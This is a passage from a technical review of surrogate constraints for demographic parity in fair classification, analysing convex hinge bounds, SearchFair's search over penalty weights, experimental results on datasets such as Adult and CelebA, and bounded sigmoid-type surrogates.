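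One side of the interval can still be informative. If c₁ is 0.05, the constraint guarantees that the classifier favours group A by at most 5 points. But c₂ must then be at least 1.95, so the constraint doesn't limit how far the classifier can favour group B. Even the one-sided guarantee requires a large difference in average scores in favour of group B. The hinge function max(t + 1, 0) is never below t + 1, so U is at least 1 plus the difference in average scores, μ_A − μ_B. U can therefore fall to 0.05 only if group B's average score is at least 0.95 higher than group A's.

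A pair of functions that are not mirror images does no better, provided that both rise with the score. A convex κ with κ(0) ≥ 1 lies on or above some line 1 + st with slope s ≥ 0, and a concave δ that is never above the indicator lies on or below some line rt with r ≥ 0. Averaging over the groups gives

$$U(f) \ge 1 + s(\mu_A-\mu_B), \qquad L(f) \le r(\mu_A-\mu_B) - 1$$

If U is below 1, then group A has the lower average score, and L is at most −1. So at most one of the two bounds is ever informative.

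The eight-person example from the previous section shows how wide the bounds can be. Group A's scores are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and group B's are 1, 1, 1 and −3. With the hinge pair, each group contributes an average of 1 to the upper surrogate gap, so U = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Each contributes −0.5 to the lower one, so L = −0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −2. The true parity gap is −0.5. A classifier that gives everyone a score of 5 has a parity gap of zero because it selects everyone, but its bounds are even wider, at −5 and 5.

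### The refined thresholds do not help

Wu and colleagues use RD⁺ and ψ to refine the thresholds c₁ and c₂. This gives slightly tighter bounds than setting both thresholds equal to the tolerance on the parity gap. For the hinge pair, we can calculate how much tighter they are.

In the example with 70 percent from group A, the smallest contribution to U was 0.2 and the smallest contribution to the parity gap was −0.4. The first is twice the second plus 1, and this holds for every value of η. It follows that U_min = 2RD⁻ + 1 = 1 − 2RD⁺. With ψ(μ) = μ, the upper bound becomes

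$$\text{parity gap} \;\le\; \mathrm{RD}^- + U(f) - U_{\min} = U(f) - (1-\mathrm{RD}^+)$$

and by the same steps the parity gap is at least L(f) + (1 − RD⁺). The refinement therefore moves each bound inwards by 1 − RD⁺, which is 0.033 on Adult.

Suppose we want to guarantee a parity gap between −τ₂ and τ₁. The constraints are then U(f) ≤ τ₁ + 1 − RD⁺ and −L(f) ≤ τ₂ + 1 − RD⁺. Adding them and using U(f) − L(f) ≥ 2 gives

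$$\tau_1 + \tau_2 \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{RD}^+ = \mathrm{RD}^+ - \mathrm{RD}^-$$

The right-hand side is the full range of parity gaps that classifiers can have on the data, which is 1.934 on Adult and 1.032 on Dutch. With the same limit in both directions, the smallest limit the method can guarantee on Adult is 0.967, but classifiers trained there without any constraint had gaps below 0.45. On the shuffled version of Adult, the limit is 0.046, but every classifier already satisfies it.

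This calculation starts from the bounds on the parity gap because the printed constraints contain sign errors. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the limit on −L has +L_max where the bounds require −L_max, which makes the problem look solvable. On Adult, with a target of 0.05 in both directions, the correct constraint is −L(f) ≤ 0.083, but the printed one is −L(f) ≤ 1.951. Classifiers can satisfy the printed constraints, but the one on −L guarantees only that the parity gap is above −1.92. The published version has the same error and also gives τ the wrong sign.

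Choosing a different ψ would not solve the problem either. Multiplying the scores of the classifier with the largest possible parity gap by a tiny positive number leaves its decisions and its gap, RD⁺, unchanged, but brings its U close to the value for all-zero scores. Any threshold on U above that value would therefore admit this classifier if its scores were scaled down enough, and could not guarantee a gap below RD⁺. The same argument applies to L and the classifier with the smallest gap, RD⁻. To guarantee tighter limits than RD⁻ and RD⁺ on both sides, a classifier would need both a lower U and a higher L than all-zero scores give. The comparison with average scores rules this out, because U can be lower only if group A's average score is below group B's, and L can be higher only if group A's average is above group B's.

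Lohaus and colleagues had already found that the refined constraints often have no solution. On their toy dataset, with linear classifiers and the hinge pair, no classifier satisfied both constraints when the tolerance was 1.13 or less in each direction, or 0 in one direction and up to 1.95 in the other. No parity gap exceeds 1, so a tolerance of 1.13 on the gap itself would permit every classifier. These numbers need not match the formula above, because Lohaus and colleagues define the extreme gaps within a given class of classifiers, while RD⁺ covers all possible classifiers. They conclude that such guarantees are "often meaningless", since the guarantees are either too loose or apply to an empty set.

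### What the experiments tested

Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on the Adult and Dutch datasets with a logistic loss and the hinge pair, and compared them with two methods by Zafar and colleagues, the covariance constraint and the piecewise linear constraint. The hinge pair gave much smaller parity gaps than either method. At the same parity gap, it also gave a lower loss than the piecewise linear method. Wu and colleagues suggest that the covariance constraint, a linear surrogate, has a large relaxation error and that the piecewise linear method, whose constraint is not convex, gets stuck at local optima.

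These results do not test the guarantee. According to the published paper, the experiments used the constraints with free tolerances, and the researchers obtained different parity gaps by "adjusting relax terms". With the hinge pair, the tolerances must add up to at least 2 for the problem to have a solution, so none of the runs could have certified a small parity gap in both directions. The small measured gaps show that the hinge pair can work well as a heuristic on two datasets.

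One reason the convex and concave bounds might do better than the linear surrogate is that they can also limit extreme scores. At the tightest equal tolerances, c₁ = c₂ = 1, a classifier meets both constraints only if the two groups have the same average score and every score is between −1 and 1. The first condition is the linear constraint with a tolerance of zero. The second prevents a few extreme scores from offsetting many ordinary ones, which is how flexible classifiers satisfy the linear constraint while remaining unfair. The paper does not report the distribution of scores or the tolerances, so it is unclear whether this explains the results on Adult and Dutch.

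Limiting the scores does not make the decisions fair. If we divide the scores in the eight-person example by 3, they all lie between −1 and 1, and both groups still have an average of 0. The classifier then satisfies the hinge pair at its tightest equal setting, but its parity gap is still −50 points.

### The same defect in a derivation of the linear constraint

Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, derived the linear constraint from bounds on the indicator. This would have given the constraint a firmer basis than Zafar and colleagues' argument from covariance. They assume that every score lies between −M and M for some constant M. On that interval,

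$$\frac{f(x)}{M} \;\le\; \mathbf{1}\{f(x)>0\} \;\le\; 1+\frac{f(x)}{M}$$

To bound the parity gap from above, we use the right-hand bound for group A and the left-hand one for group B. The gap is then at most 1 + (μ_A − μ_B)/M. Requiring this to be at most Δ, and doing the same with the groups exchanged, gives

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B| \;\le\; M(\Delta-1)$$

For any Δ below 1, the right-hand side is negative, so no classifier satisfies the constraint. Even equal average scores only guarantee a parity gap of at most 1. As with the convex and concave pairs, this is because the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is 0 at a score of zero, and these errors add up across the groups.

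The problem is easy to miss because Olfat and Aswani then replace M(Δ − 1) with a free parameter d. They note that this makes the constraint practically independent of M, but it also removes the connection with Δ. In their experiments d ranges from 0 to 0.1, which corresponds to Δ ≥ 1. *Fair and Accurate Regression* repeats the derivation with the same negative tolerance and presents the result as a relaxation, meaning a constraint that every fair classifier satisfies. A relaxation would need a tolerance of M(1 + Δ), which is so loose that it excludes very little.

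Olfat and Aswani themselves call the linear constraint "fairly weak" and add a second one, which requires the two groups' scores to have similar variances. This covers the case where the averages match but one group's scores are more spread out. The second constraint makes the problem non-convex, so their algorithm finds only a local optimum. They tested both versions on credit applicants in Germany, comparing renters with owners, and on wines, comparing white with red. The linear constraint alone improved parity over an ordinary support vector machine on both datasets, and the variance constraint often improved it further.

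*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the linear constraint by a different argument. Its bound on the parity gap applies when the surrogate's value is close to 0 or 1 for each person in the training data. This is practically impossible to ensure when the surrogate is the score itself, which can take any value. The paper therefore uses bounded, nonconvex surrogates.

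### Using different bounds for different people

The contradiction between U and L depends on using the same function κ for everyone. A convex function cannot be close to the indicator at every score, but it can be close at one score. *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (2016) therefore chooses a separate upper bound for each person.

The method first replaces the indicator with a ramp, which is 0 for scores t up to −½, rises in a straight line to 1 at ½, and stays at 1 for higher scores. The hinge max(0, ½ + t) and the constant 1 are both convex and never below the ramp. The hinge equals the ramp for scores up to ½, and the constant equals it from ½ upwards. Given a current classifier, the method uses the constant for people with high scores and the hinge for everyone else. The resulting constraints are convex and exact at the current classifier. Solving the problem with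 these constraints gives a new classifier, and the method then chooses the bounds again.

If the first classifier satisfies the ramp constraints, every later problem has at least one solution, because the current classifier always qualifies. With fixed pairs of bounds, there may be no solution. But the overall problem is no longer convex, so the result can depend on the starting point. The constraints also apply to the ramp, so people with scores between −½ and ½ can still cause a relaxation error.

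*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) uses a smooth upper bound only to calculate gradients, and uses the actual counts to decide how strongly to enforce each constraint.

### Constraints that admit every fair classifier

Wu and colleagues looked for convex constraints strict enough to guarantee fairness. One could instead look for a convex constraint loose enough to admit every fair classifier, in the hope that it would still exclude the most unfair ones. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, warn that solutions found with relaxed constraints may "either over-constrain or fail to satisfy the original constraints".

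The loose approach fails completely if the classifier has a free intercept and the data are bounded. Take any classifier f, however unfair, and a number M larger than the size of any of its scores. Then

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x)+M\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x)-M\big)$$

The classifier f + M gives everyone a positive score and f − M gives everyone a negative one, so both have a parity gap of zero. A convex set that contains two classifiers also contains their average, so a convex constraint that allows every fair classifier must also allow f. In the eight-person example, with M = 4, adding 4 to every score selects all eight people and subtracting 4 selects nobody. The average of these two fair classifiers is the original, which has a gap of −50 points.

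*Fair and Accurate Regression* proves a related result about individual decisions. It starts with a mixed-integer program in which each person has a variable z that must be 1 if their score is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. The convex relaxation lets z take any value between 0 and 1. The paper proves that if scores can be arbitrarily large, even the tightest convex relaxation allows any score to be paired with any z in that range, so a score of −10 can go with a z of 0.9.

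During training, the solver can therefore set z to ½ for everyone, which makes the parity gap appear to be zero, and then choose the classifier it would have chosen without any fairness requirement. In tests on small synthetic regression problems that penalized differences in selection rates at 41 thresholds, the minimum of the relaxed problem was on average 77 percent below the best value found for the real one.

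The paper also relates this relaxation to the methods of Zafar and Wu. The relaxation connects each score to its z through a bound M, which is valid only if it is large enough for every score. The linear and hinge constraints are similar to shrinking M below that size and tuning it. The constraint then affects the classifier, but it is no longer a relaxation of the original problem and does not guarantee a small parity gap.

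The argument about averages shows only that any convex constraint with some effect must reject some perfectly fair classifiers. The rejected ones could all be worthless, because the argument relies on classifiers that select everyone or nobody. The linear constraint already excludes many of these. If we add 100 to every score in the converse version of the eight-person example, everyone receives a "yes", but the average scores still differ by 2, so a strict linear constraint rejects the classifier. The argument therefore does not rule out a convex constraint that keeps the useful fair classifiers and excludes the unfair ones.

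One way to tell them apart is by their training loss, which is usually high for a classifier that selects everyone or nobody. *Fair and Accurate Regression* therefore builds its convex relaxation from the loss and the decisions together. Lohaus and colleagues keep the hinge bounds but use only one at a time, as a penalty, which avoids the conflict between the two constraints.

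## Choosing the penalty weight by the true metric: SearchFair

After criticizing surrogate constraints, Lohaus and colleagues propose a method called SearchFair. It trains a classifier with a convex fairness surrogate as a penalty, weighted by λ. It chooses λ using the actual parity gap, computed by counting the trained classifier's decisions, rather than the surrogate's value.

For a given λ, training returns the classifier f_λ that minimises

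$$\hat L(f) + \lambda R(f) + \beta\,\Omega(f)$$

Here L̂ is the average training loss, R is a convex surrogate gap, and Ω is a regularisation term such as the squared length of the weight vector. The weight β stays fixed while λ varies.

### Why the penalty has no absolute value

Suppose the classifier favours group A when λ is zero. An obvious penalty would be the absolute value of the surrogate gap. With this penalty, raising λ would bring the surrogate gap to zero and keep it there, regardless of the parity gap.

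SearchFair uses the signed surrogate gap instead of its absolute value. The penalty is then lower at a gap of −1 than at 0, so increasing λ keeps lowering group A's scores relative to group B's. With a large enough λ the classifier usually favours group B, so the parity gap should pass through zero as λ increases. Dropping the absolute value also preserves convexity, because taking the absolute value of a curved surrogate would turn any dip below zero into a bump.

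For R, Lohaus and colleagues use one of Wu and colleagues' hinge bounds at a time. If the classifier favours group A at λ = 0, the penalty is the upper surrogate gap U(f) from the previous section, computed with the hinge function. If it favours group B, the penalty is the same expression with the groups exchanged. (The paper's appendix prints this second case with two wrong signs, which would make it non-convex.)

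Apart from a constant, U(f) consists of hinge losses, as in a support vector machine, computed as if everyone in group A had the label "no" and everyone in group B had the label "yes". SearchFair also uses the hinge loss for the true labels, so each person has two labels in training. Among n people, the true label has weight 1/n and the group-based label has weight λ/n_A or λ/n_B. At λ = 1, the group-based label outweighs the true one for every person, since each group is smaller than the whole sample. This helps explain why Lohaus and colleagues found that raising λ from 0 to 1 usually reverses the sign of the parity gap.

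### Why some weight gives a gap of zero

The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which the population parity gap of f_λ is continuous in λ. If the gap is positive at one λ and negative at another, then by the intermediate value theorem it is zero at some λ between them.

The proof first shows that the classifier itself changes continuously. This needs two conditions. The training objective must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic function, and R must stay between −B and B for some number B. If m measures the strength of the curvature, then

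$$\lVert f_\lambda - f_{\lambda'} \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{8B}{m}}\;\sqrt{|\lambda-\lambda'|}$$

If f_λ and f_λ′ were far apart, strong convexity would give the classifier halfway between them a much lower objective value than the average of theirs. But each classifier already minimizes its own objective, and the two objectives differ only by (λ′ − λ)R. This difference is small when the weights are close, so the classifiers must be close too.

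The squared length of the weights provides the strong convexity, with m at least 2β. Lohaus and colleagues satisfy the second condition by assuming bounded features. Very large weights could still make R large, but regularisation limits the weights that training can return, which is enough for the proof. The bound can be loose, however. With B = 1, the factor √(8B/m) is 20 for β = 0.01 and 2,000 for β = 0.000001, and the experiments allowed both values. With weak regularisation, a tiny change in λ may therefore change the classifier a lot.

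The remaining conditions ensure that a small change in the classifier causes only a small change in the share of people above the threshold:

- There must be a way to measure the distance between two classifiers. For linear classifiers, the distance between their weight vectors will do.
- A small change in the classifier must change each person's score only a little.
- Almost nobody in either group may have a score of exactly zero, because a crowd on the threshold could change sides all at once. This rules out the classifier that gives everyone a score of zero.
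- Each group's features must follow a distribution with a probability density, as a Gaussian does.

Lohaus and colleagues call these conditions technical but "not very restrictive", but the last one fails for some common data. In their version of the CelebA photographs, the features are 38 yes-or-no descriptions, such as whether the person wears eyeglasses. People with the same 38 answers always cross the threshold together, so the population gap moves in steps and could jump over zero. The steps are small if no combination of answers is common.

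None of the theorem's conditions requires R to be close to the parity gap. The surrogate only determines which classifiers the search considers, so the theorem holds even when the relaxation error is large. A poor surrogate can still reduce accuracy, because the classifiers it produces may be poor. The theorem also does not guarantee that the parity gap falls steadily as λ grows. A larger λ never increases the surrogate gap, but the parity gap may rise and fall several times, and the search finds only one of the points where it is zero.

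### The binary search

The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Train with λ = 0 and compute the parity gap on the training data. Its sign determines which of the two penalties to use.
2. Train with λ = 1 and check that the gap has the opposite sign.
3. Train with the λ halfway between the current end points and compute the gap again.
4. Replace the end point whose gap has the same sign as the new one.
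5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ten halvings, then return the end point with the smaller gap.

Suppose the gap is 0.20 at λ = 0 and −0.30 at λ = 1. If the gap is −0.10 at λ = 0.5, the search continues between 0 and 0.5. If the gap is 0.06 at λ = 0.25, the search continues between 0.25 and 0.5. After ten halvings, the interval is less than 0.001 wide and the algorithm has trained twelve classifiers. The gap on a finite sample changes in steps, so it may end up close to zero but not exactly zero.

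*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) had already suggested trying a grid of penalty weights and picking the classifier with the preferred trade-off. With two groups, the grid needs only one dimension. SearchFair adds a reason to expect that some weight will give a fair classifier, and a faster way to find that weight.

The same argument works for other targets. In the example above, there must also be a λ with a gap of 0.05, because 0.05 lies between 0.20 and −0.30. In the supplement to their paper, Bendekgey and Sudderth used binary search in this way to find classifiers with a gap of 0.03 on a synthetic dataset. In their experiments on real data, the λ that brought the training gap to zero varied with the surrogate and the fairness criterion, even on the same dataset, so a value that works in one case may not work in another.

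### When both end points favour the same group

If the gaps at the two end points have the same sign, the search cannot start. The user then has to choose new end points or a different surrogate. (As written, the algorithm also stops if the gap at an end point is exactly zero, although that classifier already has parity.)

Searching a wider range of λ does not always help. In the original eight-person example, the linear surrogate gap is zero for every classifier of the form θx + b. If R is the linear surrogate, λ has no effect, so a parity gap of −50 points at λ = 0 stays at −50 points for every λ.

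Bendekgey and Sudderth make this their main objection to SearchFair. They trained logistic regression on Adult with the linear surrogate and very weak regularisation. Above a λ of about 0.066, increasing one weight kept lowering the penalty so much that accuracy had little effect on training, and this happened before the parity gap reached zero. The example shows that not every convex surrogate works, but Lohaus and colleagues do list the change of sign as a condition. The hinge penalty in their experiments is also safer than the linear one because it cannot fall below −1.

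The second objection is that the continuity theorem covers linear and kernel classifiers but not neural networks, whose training objective is not convex. Training a neural network at two nearly equal values of λ can end in different local minima, so the parity gap can jump.

Bendekgey and Sudderth tested how this restriction affects accuracy on Faces of the World, a collection of photographs, where the task is to predict whether a person is smiling. SearchFair with a kernel was much less accurate than their neural networks. The methods differed in more than convexity, however, because the networks had first been trained on CelebA, while the kernel classifier worked directly from the 150,528 numbers that encode each image.

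### Passing the surrogate test and failing the real one

Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with five baselines on six datasets, and repeated each experiment ten times. Besides Adult, Dutch and CelebA, they used COMPAS, Communities and Crime, and German Credit. COMPAS has 7,214 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who would be arrested again within two years. Communities and Crime has 1,994 US communities, grouped by their share of white residents, and the task is to predict which have above-average violent crime. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants. The groups are white and non-white defendants in COMPAS, and men and women in Adult, Dutch, CelebA and German Credit.

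Two baselines were the linear constraints of Zafar and Donini, both with a tolerance of zero. The others were Cotter's method, which also uses the actual counts, a classifier without a fairness constraint, and a constant classifier that gives everyone the same decision. All except the constant classifier came in a linear-kernel version and a more flexible RBF-kernel version.

The table gives the average size of each gap on the test data. The surrogate gap is the difference between the groups' average scores, and "covariance" refers to Zafar's constraint.

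| Dataset | Kernel | No constraint: parity gap | Covariance: surrogate gap | Covariance: parity gap | SearchFair: surrogate gap | SearchFair: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | linear | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | RBF | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Adult | linear | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adult | RBF | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Dutch | linear | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
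| Dutch | RBF | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS | linear | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | RBF | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Communities | linear | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Communities | RBF | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| German | linear | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| German | RBF | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The clearest case is CelebA with a linear kernel. The covariance constraint reduced the surrogate gap from 0.51 to 0.02, so the classifier nearly satisfied the constraint even on new data. Its parity gap was still 0.21, compared with 0.25 without any constraint. SearchFair's classifier had a parity gap of 0.02 but a surrogate gap of 0.42, so a strict linear constraint would have ruled it out. The paper reports only the sizes of these gaps, but the surrogate gap of 0.42 probably has the opposite sign to the original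 0.51, because most of the parity gap remained when the surrogate gap was near zero. If so, an absolute-value penalty would have made the search less likely to reach this classifier, because the penalty increases again once the surrogate gap passes zero.

The RBF row for Adult is another example. The covariance constraint and SearchFair both had a surrogate gap of 0.02, but the parity gap was 0.20 with the covariance constraint and 0.01 with SearchFair.

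The RBF results on COMPAS and Communities are less clear because these classifiers were also unfair by the surrogate measure on the test data. The covariance constraint required a surrogate gap of zero on the training data, but the test gap was 0.24 for COMPAS and 0.22 for Communities. Lohaus and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to overfitting. On Communities, the constraint still reduced the surrogate gap by more than 90 percent, from 2.64 to 0.22, but it reduced the parity gap by only a third, from 0.67 to 0.45.

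With a linear kernel, the covariance constraint brought the parity gap to 0.03 or less on Adult, Dutch and COMPAS. Donini's constraint gave parity gaps within 0.03 of Zafar's in every row. Cotter's method was about as fair as SearchFair overall. On COMPAS, its gap was smaller than SearchFair's with an RBF kernel (0.04) and larger with a linear kernel (0.06).

The results for the opportunity gap were more mixed. On CelebA with a linear kernel, the gap was 0.22 under either linear constraint and 0.01 with SearchFair. On Adult with an RBF kernel, it was 0.15 under Zafar's constraint, 0.17 under Donini's and 0.05 with SearchFair. The Dutch classifiers had almost no opportunity gap to begin with. But on Communities, SearchFair's gap was 0.14 with a linear kernel and 0.30 with an RBF kernel, about the same as under Zafar's constraint. The Communities results contradict the paper's statement that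 SearchFair "always obtains fairness values that are very close to zero".

### What parity cost in accuracy

The continuity theorem promises a fair classifier, not an accurate one. These are the shares of wrong decisions on the test data in the parity experiments:

| Dataset | Kernel | No constraint | Covariance | SearchFair | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | linear | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
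| CelebA | RBF | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Adult | linear | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Adult | RBF | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Dutch | linear | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Dutch | RBF | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS | linear | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| COMPAS | RBF | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Communities | linear | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Communities | RBF | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
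| German | linear | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| German | RBF | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

On Adult, every method that reached parity was about as inaccurate as the constant classifier, which gives everyone a "no" and so has perfect parity and an error of 0.24. SearchFair's fair classifier was therefore of little use there. Its results on Communities, and on COMPAS with a linear kernel, were barely better than constant decisions. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, which reuses these results in its own comparison, also notes that the fairest methods on Adult and COMPAS end up close to the constant classifier. SearchFair's real successes were on CelebA and Dutch, where it nearly eliminated the parity gap and lost 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy.

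Lohaus and colleagues also prove a separate theorem about when a fair and accurate classifier exists. It concerns classifiers that compare each person with a set of reference people, as their kernel classifiers do. Roughly, people with the same label must resemble each other more than people with different labels do, by some margin. Let μ be the largest difference between the groups in the share of people who clear this margin on the "yes" side, and let ν be the largest share of people who fall inside the margin. With enough randomly drawn reference people, there is very probably a classifier with low loss and

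$$|\text{parity gap}| \;\le\; \mu + (\nu+2\delta)\,\max\!\left(\frac1p,\;\frac1{1-p}\right)$$

where p is group A's share of the population and δ is a small number that sets the probability of failure. With μ = 0.02, ν = 0.03 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.12 for equally large groups but 0.52 if one group makes up only 10 percent of the population. The theorem doesn't show that SearchFair will find this classifier.

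### A gap of zero on the training data

The continuity theorem is about the parity gap in the population, which nobody can observe. SearchFair uses the gap on the training data instead, so its fairness guarantee holds only "up to sampling errors". Sampling error may explain the opportunity gap of 0.30 on Communities, since that experiment had only 1,500 training examples and the opportunity gap is computed only from those with a positive label. A flexible classifier can also fit the training examples so closely that their gap is a poor guide to the gap on new cases. On Faces of the World, Bendekgey and Sudderth found that a zero gap on the training data did not guarantee a zero gap on the test data.

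Small test sets also add noise to the measured gap. German Credit had 300 test examples. If the groups have 100 and 200 members and a perfectly fair classifier selects 80 percent of each in the population, the measured absolute gap will still average about 0.04. The unconstrained classifiers had a gap of 0.05, so this dataset could hardly distinguish between the methods.

### Could the linear constraints have been tuned better?

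Lohaus and colleagues chose β and the width of the RBF kernel by cross-validation, which trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. In the main experiments, they picked the most accurate settings and relied on the constraint or the search over λ for fairness. They then tried two procedures that also took fairness into account when choosing the settings. The first, which Donini and colleagues had used, picks the fairest of the sufficiently accurate settings. The second picks the most accurate of the settings with a gap below 0.05.

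Both procedures greatly improved the linear constraints, making them as fair as SearchFair and Cotter's method on most datasets. The improvement was most reliable with the RBF kernel, which fits the earlier finding that linear constraints work better on simpler classifiers. With a linear kernel, both procedures still failed for the parity and opportunity gaps on CelebA and for the opportunity gap on Adult. Tuning can therefore make up for a classifier that is too flexible, but not for every defect of the linear surrogate.

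Lohaus and colleagues reject tuning the regularisation weight as a way to make classifiers fair. The weight is supposed to control the classifier's complexity, and if it also controls fairness, one can no longer tell whether the constraint had any effect. They prefer a method that finds a fair classifier within any given family without a complicated selection procedure.

This is a good reason not to attribute the improvement to the linear surrogate. It is a weaker reason for a practitioner to avoid the procedure, because SearchFair also chooses λ by looking at the measured gap. SearchFair has the advantage that changing λ directly shifts the balance between the groups, and the theorem guarantees that some λ makes the gap zero if the gap changes sign. There is no such guarantee for β. The advantage of cross-validation is that it measures the gap on people who were not in the training data,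 while SearchFair measures it on the training data.

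## Bounded surrogates: closer to the indicator, no longer convex

SearchFair works around a poor surrogate by counting decisions after each round of training, while other researchers have looked for a better surrogate. The indicator is flat on both sides of the threshold, but a non-constant convex function can level off on only one side. Several methods therefore give up convexity and use an S-shaped curve or a ramp, both of which stay between 0 and 1.

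### The curves

Bendekgey and Sudderth use the sigmoid, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which logistic regression uses to turn a score into a predicted probability. The surrogate gap is then the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) add a steepness parameter w in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* and call σ(wr) the general sigmoid. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* uses the hyperbolic tangent, and Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022), in *SLIDE*, use a ramp that starts at the threshold.

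The last column of the table shows each surrogate applied to the original eight-person example, where the scores are 3, −1, −1, −1 in group A and 1, 1, 1, −3 in group B. The true parity gap is −0.50.

| Surrogate | g(r) | Range | Surrogate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(r) | 0 to 1 | −0.12 |
| General sigmoid, w = 5 | σ(5r) | 0 to 1 | −0.49 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, c = 3 | tanh(3 · max(0, r)) | 0 to 1 | −0.50 |
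| SLIDE, width h = 0.25 | 0 for r ≤ 0, r/h up to h, then 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.50 |
| Log-sigmoid | ln(1 + e^r) | 0 upwards, no limit | 0 |

With the plain sigmoid, the averages are 0.44 in group A and 0.56 in group B. At w = 5 they are 0.255 and 0.745, close to the selection rates of 25 and 75 percent.

The tangent and SLIDE are so accurate here because nobody has a positive score below 1. If the three selected people in group B had scores of 0.1 instead, the parity gap would still be −0.50, but SLIDE would give −0.05 and the tangent +0.03, which has the wrong sign. The paper on the tangent proves that tanh(c · max(0, r)) approaches the indicator at every fixed score as c grows. This does not bound the error for any particular c, because a small enough positive score still counts for almost nothing.

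Making the curve steeper brings it closer to the indicator but also flattens it away from the threshold. The slope of σ(wr) measures how much the surrogate gap would change if training moved a person's score. Raising w from 1 to 5 reduces the slope from about 0.20 to 0.03 at a score of 1, and from 0.045 to less than 0.000002 at a score of 3. For the same reason, the paper on the tangent uses c = 3, chosen after trying different values.

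Steepness is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, because using w = 5 is the same as multiplying every score by 5 and using the plain sigmoid.

### The log-sigmoid is a different kind of function

The log-sigmoid is convex and unbounded, despite its name. At a score of 10, its value is about 10. In the example, its surrogate gap is exactly zero, as with the linear surrogate. Group B's scores are group A's with the signs reversed, and ln(1 + e^r) − ln(1 + e^(−r)) = r, so the gap equals group A's average score, which is zero.

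Bendekgey and Sudderth recommend it because it is identical to the logistic loss of a person with a negative label. A penalty on the opportunity gap among people with negative labels therefore only changes how much each person counts in training. Suppose training without a penalty favours group A, and people with negative labels in group A make up 40 percent of all the data, while those in group B make up 20 percent. With λ = 0.1, those in group A get the weight 1 + 0.1/0.4 = 1.25 and those in group B get 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Everyone else keeps a weight of 1. For logistic regression, the problem stays convex up to λ = 0.2, where the weight of those in group B falls to zero.

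For the parity gap, they use the log-sigmoid for people with negative labels and ln σ(r) for people with positive ones, which again gives a reweighted logistic loss. They call both versions the log-sigmoid difference. It gives no useful bound on the gap in decisions, but they report excellent results with it.

### What a flat end prevents

A surrogate that falls without limit can take over training. Consider a yes-or-no feature that is more common in group A, and suppose the penalty is the signed linear surrogate gap. Lowering the feature's weight by 1 lowers the surrogate gap by the difference in how common the feature is. The cost is a higher logistic loss for people who have the feature and a positive label, and for each of them the loss rises by at most 1. The penalty therefore wins once

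$$\lambda \;>\; \frac{\text{share of all people with the feature and a positive label}}{\text{feature's frequency in A} - \text{its frequency in B}}$$

If 10 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B have the feature, and 1 percent of all people have both the feature and a positive label, the limit is 0.01/0.08 = 0.125. Above that value, training can keep lowering the objective forever by decreasing one weight. Bendekgey and Sudderth prove this for any non-negative feature and any surrogate whose slope stays positive at very low scores; the denominator of the limit is then multiplied by that slope. A symmetric result covers features more common in group B. The sigmoid does not have this problem because its slope goes to zero at both ends.

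A neural network makes the problem worse because it can learn a feature for which the limit is very low. On CelebA photographs, networks trained with the linear surrogate had mean log-likelihoods 1,000 times worse than those trained with the other surrogates. The damage was smaller on Faces of the World and on Yelp reviews, where the networks had already been trained on other data.

In a synthetic example, the same paper compared the linear surrogate with a log-sigmoid version of the convex upper bound U(f). Without a constraint, accuracy was 0.89 and the parity gap was 0.33. Both surrogates reduced the gap to 0.03, with an accuracy of 0.74. The researchers then added one person from group B with a positive label and feature values of 1,000, about a hundred times larger than anyone else's. At the same parity gap, accuracy under the linear surrogate fell to 0.53, but the log-sigmoid classifier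 did not change. In the upper bound, group B enters through g(−f(x)), which is almost zero for a very high score, so raising that score further hardly changes the bound. An unbounded surrogate can therefore be safe from such outliers if it is flat in the direction in which the penalty pushes scores.

The sigmoid can also serve as an upper bound, because 2σ(r) is never below the indicator. Replacing the indicator in the sum form of the parity gap gives

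$$\text{parity gap} \;\le\; 2 \times \text{sigmoid gap} + 1$$

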